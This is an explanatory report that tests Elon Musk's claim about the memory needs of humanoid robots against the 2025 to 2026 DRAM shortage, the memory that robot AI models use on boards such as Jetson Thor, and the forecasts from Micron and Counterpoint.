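# Elon Musk's claim that humanoid robots will need more memory than everything else on Earth

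## Memory chips and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

On 26 October 2026, Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, wrote on X that humanoid robots' need for RAM "will exceed everything else on Earth". Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

The post came during a severe shortage of memory chips. Since the second half of 2025, companies building AI data centres have ordered more of these chips than the industry can make. In August 2026 the market research firm Gartner (2026) expected world memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026. Testing Musk's claim requires comparing the memory in one robot, multiplied by the number of robots built in a year, with the world's yearly output of memory, which is surprisingly hard to determine for such a large industry.

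### Kinds of memory and how to measure them

In Musk's post, RAM (random-access memory) means DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), a computer's working memory. It holds the program the processor is running and the data it is using. DRAM stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash, the storage chip in phones and solid-state drives, traps charge behind an insulator, where it stays for years without power. NAND is far cheaper per gigabyte but far slower, so a computer keeps its files on NAND and copies what it needs into DRAM. An AI model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are stored on NAND, and the computer has to copy them into DRAM when someone starts the model.

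DRAM comes in several forms. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, and servers use it on plug-in boards called RDIMMs. LPDDR is a low-power version for phones, cars and robots, and recently for AI servers too. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips connected vertically through the silicon, and it sits beside the AI chip in a data centre. GDDR7 is used in graphics cards and some AI chips. All of them are made on silicon wafers in the same kind of factory, so a manufacturer at full capacity can make more HBM only by making less of something else.

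Capacity is how much data a memory can hold, in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is how much it can deliver in a second. A common DDR5 module makes 6,400 million transfers a second over 64 data lines, or about 51 GB per second. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines and delivers about 2,000 GB per second under the published standard. Bandwidth matters because a typical language model reads all its weights for every fragment of a word it produces. If the weights take up 16 GB, the DDR5 module can supply them about three times a second and the HBM4 stack about 125 times. A model therefore needs enough capacity to hold its weights and enough bandwidth to run quickly. Musk's claim is about capacity, and so are nearly all the figures for the shortage.

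Chipmakers measure memory in bits, while computer buyers measure it in bytes, which are eight bits each. A terabit (Tbit) is a trillion bits, or 1,000 gigabits, which equals 125 gigabytes (GB). A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and an exabyte (EB) is a billion gigabytes. Analysts usually quote memory prices per gigabit, and $1 per gigabit equals $8 per gigabyte.

### How much DRAM the world makes

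TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) gives a figure of 40 EB for world DRAM output in 2026, about 5 GB for every person alive. TrendForce is a Taiwanese research firm that follows memory closely, but the figure deserves less weight than its name suggests, because it came from the firm's news desk, which works separately from its researchers. The news desk was relaying a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, Commercial Times, which attributed the number to unnamed industry experts and gave no method.

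Dividing DRAM revenue by price gives a check on shipments. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), from the trade news site Evertiq, gives TrendForce's revenue figure for the same quarter as $192.6 billion. The result is about 101 billion gigabits, or 12.7 EB, in three months. Four such quarters would make 51 EB, but shipments were growing through the year, by about 4% in the third quarter on Counterpoint's count, so the total for the calendar year is probably nearer 50 EB.

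This is also an estimate, and it combines numbers from two firms that may not cover quite the same products. Counterpoint's own revenue figure, just under $200 billion, would raise the result slightly. Part of the gap between 40 and 50 EB comes from growth that the newspaper's experts did not foresee. They assumed that capacity grows by 10 to 15% a year. But Micron, the largest American memory maker, told investors on 30 September 2026 that it expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-twenties that year. (鲍's *美光电话会* gives a Chinese transcript of the call.) Using the faster growth in the December estimate raises it to about 44 EB. A range of 40 to 50 EB seems fair for 2026, with the upper half more likely because it is based on actual sales.

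Three companies earn most of the revenue from DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea had 37.8% and 28.7% of it, and Micron had 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq. The Chinese maker CXMT had 9%, down from 10% the quarter before, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data. Nanya and Winbond of Taiwan, which make older types of chip, had about 3% between them. CXMT's share of the gigabytes sold is probably larger than its share of revenue, since the three leaders sell more of the expensive kinds of DRAM.

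### How AI data centres caused the shortage

The memory industry entered the AI boom after a slump. *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that revenue fell to between $85 and $90 billion at the low point of 2023. Such slumps had recurred for decades. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a cycle in which high prices lead makers to overbuild, the new supply floods the market, prices collapse and makers cut back. Companies that had just been through a collapse had little reason to start building factories that would open in 2025 or 2026.

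Demand for HBM, which AI chips need for its bandwidth, came first. The analysis behind the 40 EB figure estimated that one GB of HBM takes four times as much production capacity as one GB of ordinary DRAM, and one GB of GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much. HBM takes more because each chip loses area to vertical connections and extra data lines, and one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack. If a factory that makes 100 GB of DDR5 moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM, it will make 90 GB of DDR5 and 2.5 GB of HBM in the same time, for a total of 92.5 GB.

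The ratio of four is at the high end. Bajarin estimates that HBM takes about three times as much silicon area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts its manufacturing cost at roughly three times that of ordinary DRAM. Bajarin also calculates that moving 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month to HBM removes the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM. That overstates the effect, because each wafer moved to HBM removes only one wafer of DDR5. The factor of three means that the wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes of HBM as it would have of DDR5.

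TrendForce relayed a projection that AI would need 3 EB of fast memory in 2026. About 1.5 EB was for serving users of Google's Gemini, Amazon's Bedrock and ChatGPT, and half of that was spare capacity. Meta, Apple and the Chinese market accounted for another 0.8 EB, and training new models for 0.5 EB. Three exabytes is only 7.5% of the world supply of 40 EB, but the share rises to nearly 20% when weighted for the extra capacity that HBM and GDDR7 take. The estimate is rough, partly because it includes space for checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, which engineers normally keep on NAND drives. More importantly, it covers only fast memory, which was not the greater source of pressure on supply in 2026.

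By late 2025 cloud companies were shifting their spending from training models to inference, which means running finished models for users. They bought general-purpose servers as well as AI servers for this, along with RDIMMs of every size, as TrendForce explained in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). AI agents came next. These programs work through long tasks by searching, calling other software and running code, and much of that work runs on ordinary processors, or CPUs. AI data centres used to have about four graphics processors (GPUs), the usual AI chips, for every CPU. Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网 show that the ratio has fallen to two to one and is heading for one to one, and TechInsights describes the same shift.

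Every extra CPU needs its own DRAM, and the amount per CPU is also growing. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's newest AI racks, Vera Rubin, has 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. This DRAM is LPDDR, a type once used mainly in phones. Telecom Live's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone* reported that Counterpoint had already listed the growing amount of LPDDR5 in AI data centres among the causes of the first quarter's record revenue. Makers of phones, cars and robots therefore have to bid against cloud companies for the same type of chip.

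By the third quarter of 2026, LPDDR revenue was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier and DDR revenue six times, while HBM revenue had only about doubled, so HBM's share of the DRAM market fell. Ordinary DRAM had become so scarce that, according to TechInsights, HBM sold for nearly the same price per gigabyte despite costing about three times as much to make. HBM therefore explains only part of the shortage. It took capacity out of an industry with none to spare, and demand for ordinary server memory then did more to drive prices in 2026.

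Buyers' fear of going without chips made the shortage worse. Makers' stocks were down to three or four weeks of supply in February 2026, by Bajarin's estimate, and some customers were already asking for chips for 2028. Cloud companies accepted higher prices, and other buyers followed to secure their allocations, according to the TrendForce analysis in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge*. Makers gave most of their additional capacity to servers and left PC and phone companies to share the rest. Those companies' shipments fell by about 20%, TechRadar reported. Even Samsung's phone business made an operating loss in the quarter when the company as a whole posted a record profit.

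### Prices and revenue in 2026

DRAM revenue had already begun to climb in the third quarter of 2025. It rose 30.9% from the previous quarter to $41.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), and a year later it was more than four and a half times as large. The steepest rise came in the first half of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* reports that makers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter. The table gives TrendForce's revenue figures for each quarter, with the three leading makers' shares.

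| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4bn | +30.9% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6bn | +29.4% | 36.0% | 32.1% | 22.4% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0bn | +81.0% | 38.5% | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7bn | +59.5% | 39.4% | 24.9% | 23.3% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6bn | +24.5% | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% |

Most of the growth came from higher prices. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM, which large buyers negotiate with the makers, rose by 93 to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce forecast further rises of 58 to 63% in the second quarter, 13 to 18% in the third and 10 to 15% in the fourth. Together, these increases would bring contract prices at the end of 2026 to about four times their level a year earlier.

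The contract price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which holds 2 GB, also rose, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures TechRadar takes from Fortune. That is an increase from $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte. Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte, is lower, but it covers all kinds of DRAM and all kinds of contract. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, recalled that prices were once 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and expected HBM4 to approach $4.

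NAND prices have also risen. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports for Counterpoint that third-quarter NAND revenue was up around 400% year on year, while makers shipped 14% more bits. The average bit therefore cost more than four times as much as a year earlier.

Forecasts of memory revenue have lagged behind the market. In February Bajarin expected $550 to $570 billion for 2026; by August Gartner expected $837 billion, and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Even Gartner's 2026 figure now looks low. Its growth rates, 247% for DRAM and 372% for NAND, imply about $560 billion in DRAM revenue for the year. TrendForce's figures put DRAM revenue at $444 billion by the end of September, and if the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $637 billion. Unless the two firms count revenue very differently, prices rose above Gartner's August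 forecast within weeks.

Memory has become one of the largest costs of a data centre. Lichtenberg reports that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated in June that it made up roughly 35% of capital spending on AI infrastructure. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and NAND at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and projected 68% in 2027, when total capital spending would be 50% higher. The 2027 projection seems implausible. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 goes on things other than memory, and in 2027 that would fall to $48 out of $150. They would have to more than double their spending on memory while spending less on processors, networks and buildings combined. Gartner expects revenue from memory to grow by only 28% in 2027, and revenue from all other chips to grow by a fifth.

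### When new factories start

Money cannot end the shortage quickly, because a memory factory needs a cleanroom, a large hall with almost dust-free air, which takes years to build. In the meantime, makers get more out of their existing factories by moving production to finer circuits, which put more bits on each wafer. TrendForce expected most of the growth in 2026 to come from this. That is consistent with Bajarin's estimate that the number of wafers grows by only 6 to 8% a year. At that rate, shipments can grow by a quarter only if each wafer yields about 17% more bits, after the losses from HBM.

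Micron gave the most detailed timetable in the September call that 鲍 transcribes. Its first new factory in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027, and the company expects meaningful shipments from its Tongluo site in Taiwan at about the same time. A new NAND factory in Singapore is due in the second half of 2028, and a second Idaho factory and an extension in Japan should start late that year. The New York factory, where construction began in January 2026, follows in 2030. Micron warned that a new factory contributes significantly only several quarters after its first output, which means 2028 for the first Idaho factory.

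Bajarin expected no significant output from new Samsung and SK Hynix factories before the second half of 2027. Counterpoint expects the industry's main new factories to begin production only in 2028.

Micron's management said that 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026 and that it could not foresee when supply and demand would balance again. SK Hynix has forecast a shortage until 2030. Both companies profit when customers believe this, but Gartner, which sells no chips, also expects a tight market in 2027 despite the added capacity. Peter Shu, chairman of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Transcend, is more doubtful and said prices were about to level off, though they were unlikely to fall. Arya sees a risk that high prices may lead phone and car makers with thin margins to buy fewer chips, and that the unsold chips could eventually produce a glut.

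### Take-or-pay contracts

Large buyers have responded by signing contracts for years ahead. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer promises to buy a fixed volume and pays for it whether or not it takes delivery. A cloud company that has promised to buy 100 million GB in a year but needs only 70 million still pays for all 100 million. In return, the maker guarantees the supply, which is valuable in a shortage.

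Micron calls its version strategic customer agreements. It had signed 16 by June 2026, mostly for the five years from 2026 to 2030. Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. Under the largest agreements, the customer pays the market price, but never more than a set ceiling or less than a set floor.

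The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron has not published the floor, but its managers said it would keep the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, above the company's peak in any earlier boom. Lichtenberg puts that peak at a little over 60%. Micron's margin in the June quarter was 84.9%, so production costs were about 15% of the price. If costs stay the same, a price about 40% as high would give a margin of 62%. Customers have therefore agreed to pay at least about 40% of the mid-2026 price until 2030, even if the market collapses, which is remarkable protection for a memory maker compared with earlier slumps.

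Micron's customers had also put up $22 billion in security by June, about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are bank guarantees. S&P Global (2026) notes that Micron may use the deposits freely and that the $100 billion the company gave as the value of the agreements is the minimum it can legally enforce. By 30 September there were 26 agreements, about $150 billion in contracted orders and $32 billion in security, and some contracts ran to 2031. About a quarter of this revenue has no fixed price range and depends on prices that the parties renegotiate from time to time.

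The contracts affect both supply and price. Micron's finance chief said the company could commit money to new factories so far ahead because the agreements made demand easier to foresee. It planned to invest about $25 billion in the six months from September 2026 and more in the six months after that. Across the industry, large buyers' long-term agreements now put price ceilings on nearly half of all DRAM purchases by volume. TrendForce, in the December figures from Evertiq, gives this as one reason price rises are slowing.

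A buyer without such an agreement is in a weaker position. Customers have already committed to more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027, most of its negotiations now concern 2028, and the company says that new agreements have higher prices than the old ones. If makers of humanoid robots come to need large amounts of memory, they will enter this market late. TechInsights found humanoid robots "largely absent from today's demand models".

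## What a humanoid robot keeps in its memory

How much DRAM a humanoid robot needs depends mainly on the AI model that controls it. This is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into commands for the motors. The industry calls this kind of AI "physical AI". The model, its working data and the rest of the robot's software share the memory of a computer inside the robot's body, and the size of that memory is the first number needed to test Musk's claim.

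### Robot computers up to 2026

Many developers buy this computer from Nvidia, whose Jetson modules combine a CPU, a GPU and LPDDR memory. Tesla designs its own chips, and its next two are AI5 and AI6. Humanoid makers mostly choose LPDDR over the faster HBM because their robots run on batteries, as Kwon (2026) explains in *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략*, a Korean news report.

The larger version of Jetson AGX Orin, from 2022, has 64 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 204.8 GB per second, according to Nvidia's comparison of its boards. Jetson Thor followed in August 2025. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists 128 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, a power limit of 130 watts and up to 7.5 times Orin's computing speed. Memory capacity doubled, but bandwidth grew by only a third.

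The newest modules have less memory. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the T3000, with 32 GB and the same bandwidth of 273 GB per second, and the T2000, with 16 GB. Both are due in early 2027. Nvidia presented the T3000 as a way to reduce costs "amid high memory prices". It has 96 GB less than the largest Thor module. That much memory would cost about $1,460 per robot at the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, $15.20 per gigabyte, though Nvidia's own price for LPDDR is probably different. Nvidia also reported that two humanoid makers, UBTech and Agile Robots, had trimmed their software enough to move from the 64 GB version of Orin to the 32 GB one.

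### The model's weights

A model's weights are usually the largest single item in the robot's memory. Their size is the number of weights, or parameters, times the bytes used for each. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each needs 14 GB. Engineers can save space by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization. The same model takes 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors stored with the rounded weights.

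Most published robot models are smaller than that. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 widely used open models with between 0.45 billion and 8 billion parameters, or about 0.9 to 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Eleven have fewer than 4 billion parameters. Several keep some weights at 32 bits, so they are somewhat larger than this calculation gives. Companies may well use larger unpublished models, but their robots have to run them on much the same hardware.

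A humanoid often runs more than one model. *Helix* (February 2025), from the American robot maker Figure, describes a model of 7 billion parameters that interprets the scene and the instruction, and one of 80 million that moves the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) adds a third network of 10 million parameters for balance and contact. At 16 bits per parameter, the three would take 14 GB, 160 MB and 20 MB, so the first model would use nearly all of the space.

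### Working data, sensors and control software

A running model also keeps intermediate results for the images and words it has already processed, so it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every moment the model has to keep in memory. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cache's size for π0 (pi-zero), a model of 2.7 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The paper counts three camera images as one moment.

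| Moments remembered | Key-value cache | Total memory | Calculated speed on Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 GB | 5.1 GB | 19.0 per second |
| 100 | 1.3 GB | 6.4 GB | 8.1 per second |
| 1,000 | 13.2 GB | 18.3 GB | 1.3 per second |
| 10,000 | 131.8 GB | 137.0 GB | does not fit |

The real π0 uses only the current moment, so its cache is tiny. But a robot that stored ten moments a second would reach 1,000 moments in 100 seconds and 10,000 in less than 17 minutes. In theory, a long memory is the easiest way to fill a robot's DRAM. In practice, the robot would slow down long before its DRAM was full, and a designer would store fewer images or summarise them.

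Camera buffers are fairly small. π0 works with images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150 kilobytes each. An uncompressed 4K frame is about 25 MB, but even six 4K cameras with ten buffered frames each would need only 1.5 GB. Touch and joint sensors produce far less data. A thousand sensors that each send a four-byte reading a thousand times a second generate 4 MB per second.

Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* (2026) also lists motion logs and the data a robot gathers as it maps its surroundings and learns. But the article counts DRAM and flash together as storage, and most of these records can stay in flash until the robot needs them.

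The control software is small. Figure's balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and needs about 20 MB. The operating system, drivers and AI libraries take more. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share one memory, so extra copies of images and weights made for the CPU leave less for the GPU. Nvidia reported that robot makers and an industrial supplier had saved up to 15 GB through software optimization, more than the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up at 16 bits. Nvidia did not break this figure down, so some of the saving may have come from compressing the models.

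In a humanoid of 2026, these parts add up to about 22 GB: 14 GB of weights, 1.3 GB of cache for 100 moments, 1.5 GB of camera buffers and perhaps 5 GB for the operating system and libraries. That would fit on a 32 GB module, and compressing the weights to 8 bits would reduce the total to 15 GB.

### Why bandwidth limits useful capacity

A robot could have far more memory than this, but its computer has to read the memory fast enough to keep the robot moving. The highest possible number of passes through a model per second is the bandwidth divided by the bytes read per pass. For a 7-billion-parameter model that reads each weight once, Jetson Thor's 273 GB per second gives these limits:

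| Bits per parameter | Weights | Limit on Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 19.5 passes per second |
| 8 | 7 GB | 39 passes per second |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 78 passes per second |

Real models run more slowly, partly because they read some weights several times. π0 has a main part of about 2.4 billion parameters, which runs once per pass, and an action part of 0.3 billion, which runs ten times to refine a rough movement into a precise one. At 16 bits, the main part reads 4.8 GB and the action part 6 GB. Reading all 10.8 GB takes at least 40 milliseconds, which limits the model to 25 passes per second. Jiang and colleagues, who also counted the intermediate data, calculated 53 milliseconds, or 19 passes per second. In their calculation, the action part took half of the time, though it has only a ninth of the parameters. Their method assumes ideal software. On a desktop graphics card, π0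 ran at 73 to 83% of the speed the method predicted.

The comparison between Orin and Thor shows how much bandwidth matters. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model, MolmoAct, on both. By the paper's figures, Thor has five times Orin's computing power, but it ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, close to the increase in bandwidth. MolmoAct generates written reasoning before it acts, and the processor has to read the model's weights again for every fragment of that text. Each decision took 20 to 30 seconds, which is 200 to 300 times too long for control at ten decisions a second.

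Memory bandwidth is one of several limits on how quickly a model makes decisions. The models that Xu and colleagues measured on Thor took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds per decision. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of that variation, and the number of times a model repeats its action step mattered more. After they optimized the software of two models, memory bandwidth still limited the action step, but inefficient code now limited image processing, and preparing the images on the CPU took 39% of one model's time.

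Memory bandwidth still severely limits larger models. If a model filled all 128 GB of Thor's memory and read everything once per pass, it could run at most 2.1 times a second. Jiang and colleagues calculated the same speed for an enlarged π0 with 16.7 billion parameters. Its weights fill only a quarter of that memory, but its action part runs ten times each time the model runs. Nvidia says that the T3000, which has a quarter of the largest module's memory capacity and the same bandwidth, runs AI models at a similar speed. A robot maker who adds LPDDR without raising the bandwidth therefore gains little, unless most of the data can go unread during each pass.

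### Robot models on real hardware

Robots already work within these limits. Xu and colleagues measured the speeds in the table for GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia's open model for humanoids) and π0.5 (the successor to π0), using optimized software and 4-bit weights.

| System | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7 billion and 80 million | 14.2 GB | Two low-power GPUs | 7–9 and 200 times a second |
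| Gemini Robotics On-Device | Not published | Unknown | On the robot | 250 milliseconds per cycle |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 6.3 GB | Jetson Thor | 46 milliseconds per call |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 8.3 GB | Jetson Thor | 44 milliseconds per call |

The 250-millisecond figure for Google DeepMind's model comes from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* (2025) and covers the full time from camera image to movement. The second version of the model appeared in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives no parameter count and says the model has trouble controlling robots with many joints. Google DeepMind tested it mainly on standing robots with two arms, so these tests do not show how much memory a walking humanoid needs.

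Published speeds for one model also vary widely. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), π0.5 ran at about 5 calls a second on Thor while it moved a real robot arm. It reached 13.4 calls a second in *rMuscle* (2026) and about 23, or 44 milliseconds per call, in tests by Xu and colleagues. The three groups used different settings, so the differences between their results don't reliably measure progress. But Xu and colleagues started from 318 milliseconds per call on the same board with the same workload, so software and compression alone made the model seven times faster.

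A robot can move smoothly even when its model runs only a few times a second, because each run can produce a series of movements. π0.5 can generate 50 at a time. A controller that carries out 20 a second takes two and a half seconds to get through them, and the robot may react late if someone moves a cup it is reaching for during that time.

### What increases memory per robot

Kwon, drawing on Counterpoint's research, names two developments that raise memory use. One is end-to-end control, in which a single large model replaces separate programs for vision, planning and movement. The other is the world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change, such as where a cup will go if the robot pushes it. The robot has to hold the world model's weights in memory, along with the predicted images if the model generates them.

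World models need not be large, though. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, released for Thor in July 2026, predicts and generates actions with 4 billion parameters, which take up 8 GB at 16 bits each. FastWAM, another model of this type that Xu and colleagues tested, has 6 billion. Both are smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that Figure was running in early 2025.

Vishwanathan and colleagues expect robots to need models of 10 to 100 billion parameters for general-purpose work. They base this on earlier research in which robots performed better with larger models, but they did not test whether robots need models that large. A model of 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 50 GB at 4 bits. Micron expects future humanoids to need about as much memory as highly automated cars, which it estimates need 200 GB or more.

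To run such models quickly, a robot would need faster memory as well as more of it. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated Thor with GDDR7 at 1,000 GB per second and with LPDDR6 chips that do part of the computing themselves, at 2,180 GB per second. Both sped up the models considerably, but the larger ones still fell well short of 10 decisions a second. GDDR7 would also strain chipmakers more than ordinary DRAM, because it takes more factory capacity per gigabyte.

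Models that use only some of their weights at a time are less limited by bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and activates a few of them for each fragment of text it processes. All the experts have to be in memory, but the computer reads only the active ones. In Maheshwari's figures for Thor, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, produced 226 fragments a second, compared with 79 for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

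The gain was less than threefold, although the active part is about ten times smaller. One likely reason is that Thor was serving up to eight requests at once, and different requests use different experts. A robot that handles one request at a time could gain more. If a robot held 100 GB of weights but read only 14 GB per pass, Thor could in principle run the model 19.5 times a second. The ability to store many weights while reading only a few per pass is the strongest technical reason to expect robots to carry much more DRAM. But the measured gain comes from language models that write text, and the same benefit would still have to be shown in robots doing physical tasks.

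### What reduces memory per robot

Compression reduces both the memory a model takes up and the time needed to read it. Xu and colleagues compared the movements produced by two compressed models with those of the 16-bit versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The 8-bit versions scored at least 0.998 and the 4-bit versions at least 0.93. The 4-bit movements could still differ noticeably from the originals, and the comparison did not measure how often a robot would drop the cup. Specialized 4-bit software existed for only two of the 18 models.

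Compression is less certain to save battery power. *LoopQ* (2026) tested compressed models on Thor in ten simulated tasks, and compression never lowered total energy use. But the simulator ran on the same board, and the energy it used may have hidden a small saving.

Smaller models also reduce the memory a robot needs, provided they can do the job. At 16 bits per parameter, replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one saves 6 GB. High memory prices give robot makers a reason to look for such savings, and Nvidia now offers software agents that search a robot's programs for wasted memory.

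### What has to run on the robot

A robot can also leave its largest model in a data centre. Maheshwari divides a humanoid's software into four layers: access to sensors and motors, real-time control, perception and movement planning, and high-level reasoning. Delay matters most for real-time control, because a robot has to correct a stumble in less than a second. It matters least for reasoning, such as deciding which dish to put away first, which can take a second.

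Figure's balance network runs 1,000 times a second, so each cycle lasts one millisecond. Jiang and colleagues assumed that a signal takes at least 2.5 milliseconds in each direction over Wi-Fi 7, the latest generation of Wi-Fi, and at least 10 over a 5G mobile network. Even for the network that moves the limbs, which runs 200 times a second, a round trip to a server over Wi-Fi 7 would take the entire 5-millisecond cycle. Balance, control of force on contact and the fast correction of movements therefore have to run on the robot. So does an emergency stop, because it must work when the connection fails. Figure's two fast networks together have 90 million parameters, which take up only 180 MB at 16 bits each.

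Slower decisions leave more choice. Gasgoo argues that the delay in reaching the cloud makes fine manipulation impossible, but the calculations by Jiang and colleagues support this only for poor connections. They compared π0 on Thor with π0 on a B100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU:

| Where π0 runs | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, on the robot | 53 milliseconds |
| B100 nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 milliseconds |
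| B100 nearby, over 5G | 28 milliseconds |
| B100 nearby, over 4G | 73 milliseconds |
| B100 in a distant data centre, over 4G | 273 milliseconds |

These times apply only if the connection never drops. Xu and colleagues note that wireless links are often unreliable and that some camera images are too private to send to a server, which would apply to many homes. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many robots have to work without an internet connection.

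Google DeepMind offers developers both arrangements. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model available through Google's online services, plans tasks that last several minutes and passes the individual steps to an action model. A smaller action model can run on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer version of the main action model on 10 November. Google DeepMind recommends using separate low-level controllers alongside its on-device model for balance and force control.

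The amount of data a robot must exchange with a server depends heavily on where developers split the work. Jiang and colleagues considered running the main part of π0 on a server and its action part on the robot. The robot would then have to download the key-value cache before every decision, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. Over either connection, this split is slower than running everything on the robot. Helix needs far less traffic because its large model sends its small one only a single list of numbers. Figure runs both on the robot, but the same design could work with the large model in a data centre.

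Several robots could then share one copy of the weights. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100 can run π0 up to 314 times a second, enough for 31 robots making ten decisions a second each. If each robot carried its own copy of about 5 GB, the 31 robots would need about 155 GB of LPDDR in total. The server needs only one copy, in HBM. HBM takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than LPDDR, but that one copy would still use only about a tenth of the capacity needed for the 31 it replaces.

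## Forecasts of robot memory by Micron and Counterpoint, June to October 2026

The software of a humanoid built in 2026 needs about 22 GB of DRAM. Two forecasts for later robots drew wide press coverage that autumn. Micron expected a humanoid to need more than 200 GB. Counterpoint Research expected an average of 39 GB in 2030, a forecast that Musk dismissed on 26 October. For the same number of robots, Micron's figure implies about five times as much memory as Counterpoint's.

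### Micron's comparisons with cars

Micron derives its figure from cars, which the industry grades by how much they can do without a driver. A Level 2 (L2) car steers and brakes by itself while the driver watches the road, and the industry calls more capable systems of this kind L2+. An L3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over on request. An L4 car needs no driver within a set area or set conditions.

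The comparison dates from March, when Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) put the average car at about 16 GB of DRAM and L4 cars at more than 300 GB. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, predicted that a humanoid would have a computer that "rivals that of a high-end L4-capable automobile" and would therefore need a lot of memory. He gave no figure in gigabytes for the robot, but PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs* applied the 300 GB figure to both cars and humanoids.

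In the call of 24 June, Mehrotra compared humanoids with a different kind of car, saying they "carry 10 times the amount of memory as an average L2+ vehicle" (Micron, 2026). Despite the present tense, this makes more sense as a forecast. If an L2+ car has at least the 16 GB of an average car, the robot would have at least 160 GB, but the largest Jetson module on sale had 128 GB.

By August another Micron executive, Sumit Sadana, was talking about hundreds of gigabytes of DRAM per robot. On 30 September Mehrotra discussed L4 cars again. According to 鲍's transcript, he said that cars at L4 and above usually have more than 200 GB of memory and several terabytes of storage, both more than ten times what L2+ and L3 cars have today. He expected humanoids to need about as much as the L4 cars.

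| Date in 2026 | Micron's comparison | DRAM per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | A computer to rival that of a high-end L4 car | Over 300 GB, if the memory matches too |
| 24 June | Ten times the memory of an average L2+ car | 200 to 300 GB, or 800 GB, depending on the car |
| August | None | Hundreds of GB |
| 30 September | About as much as an L4 car | Over 200 GB |

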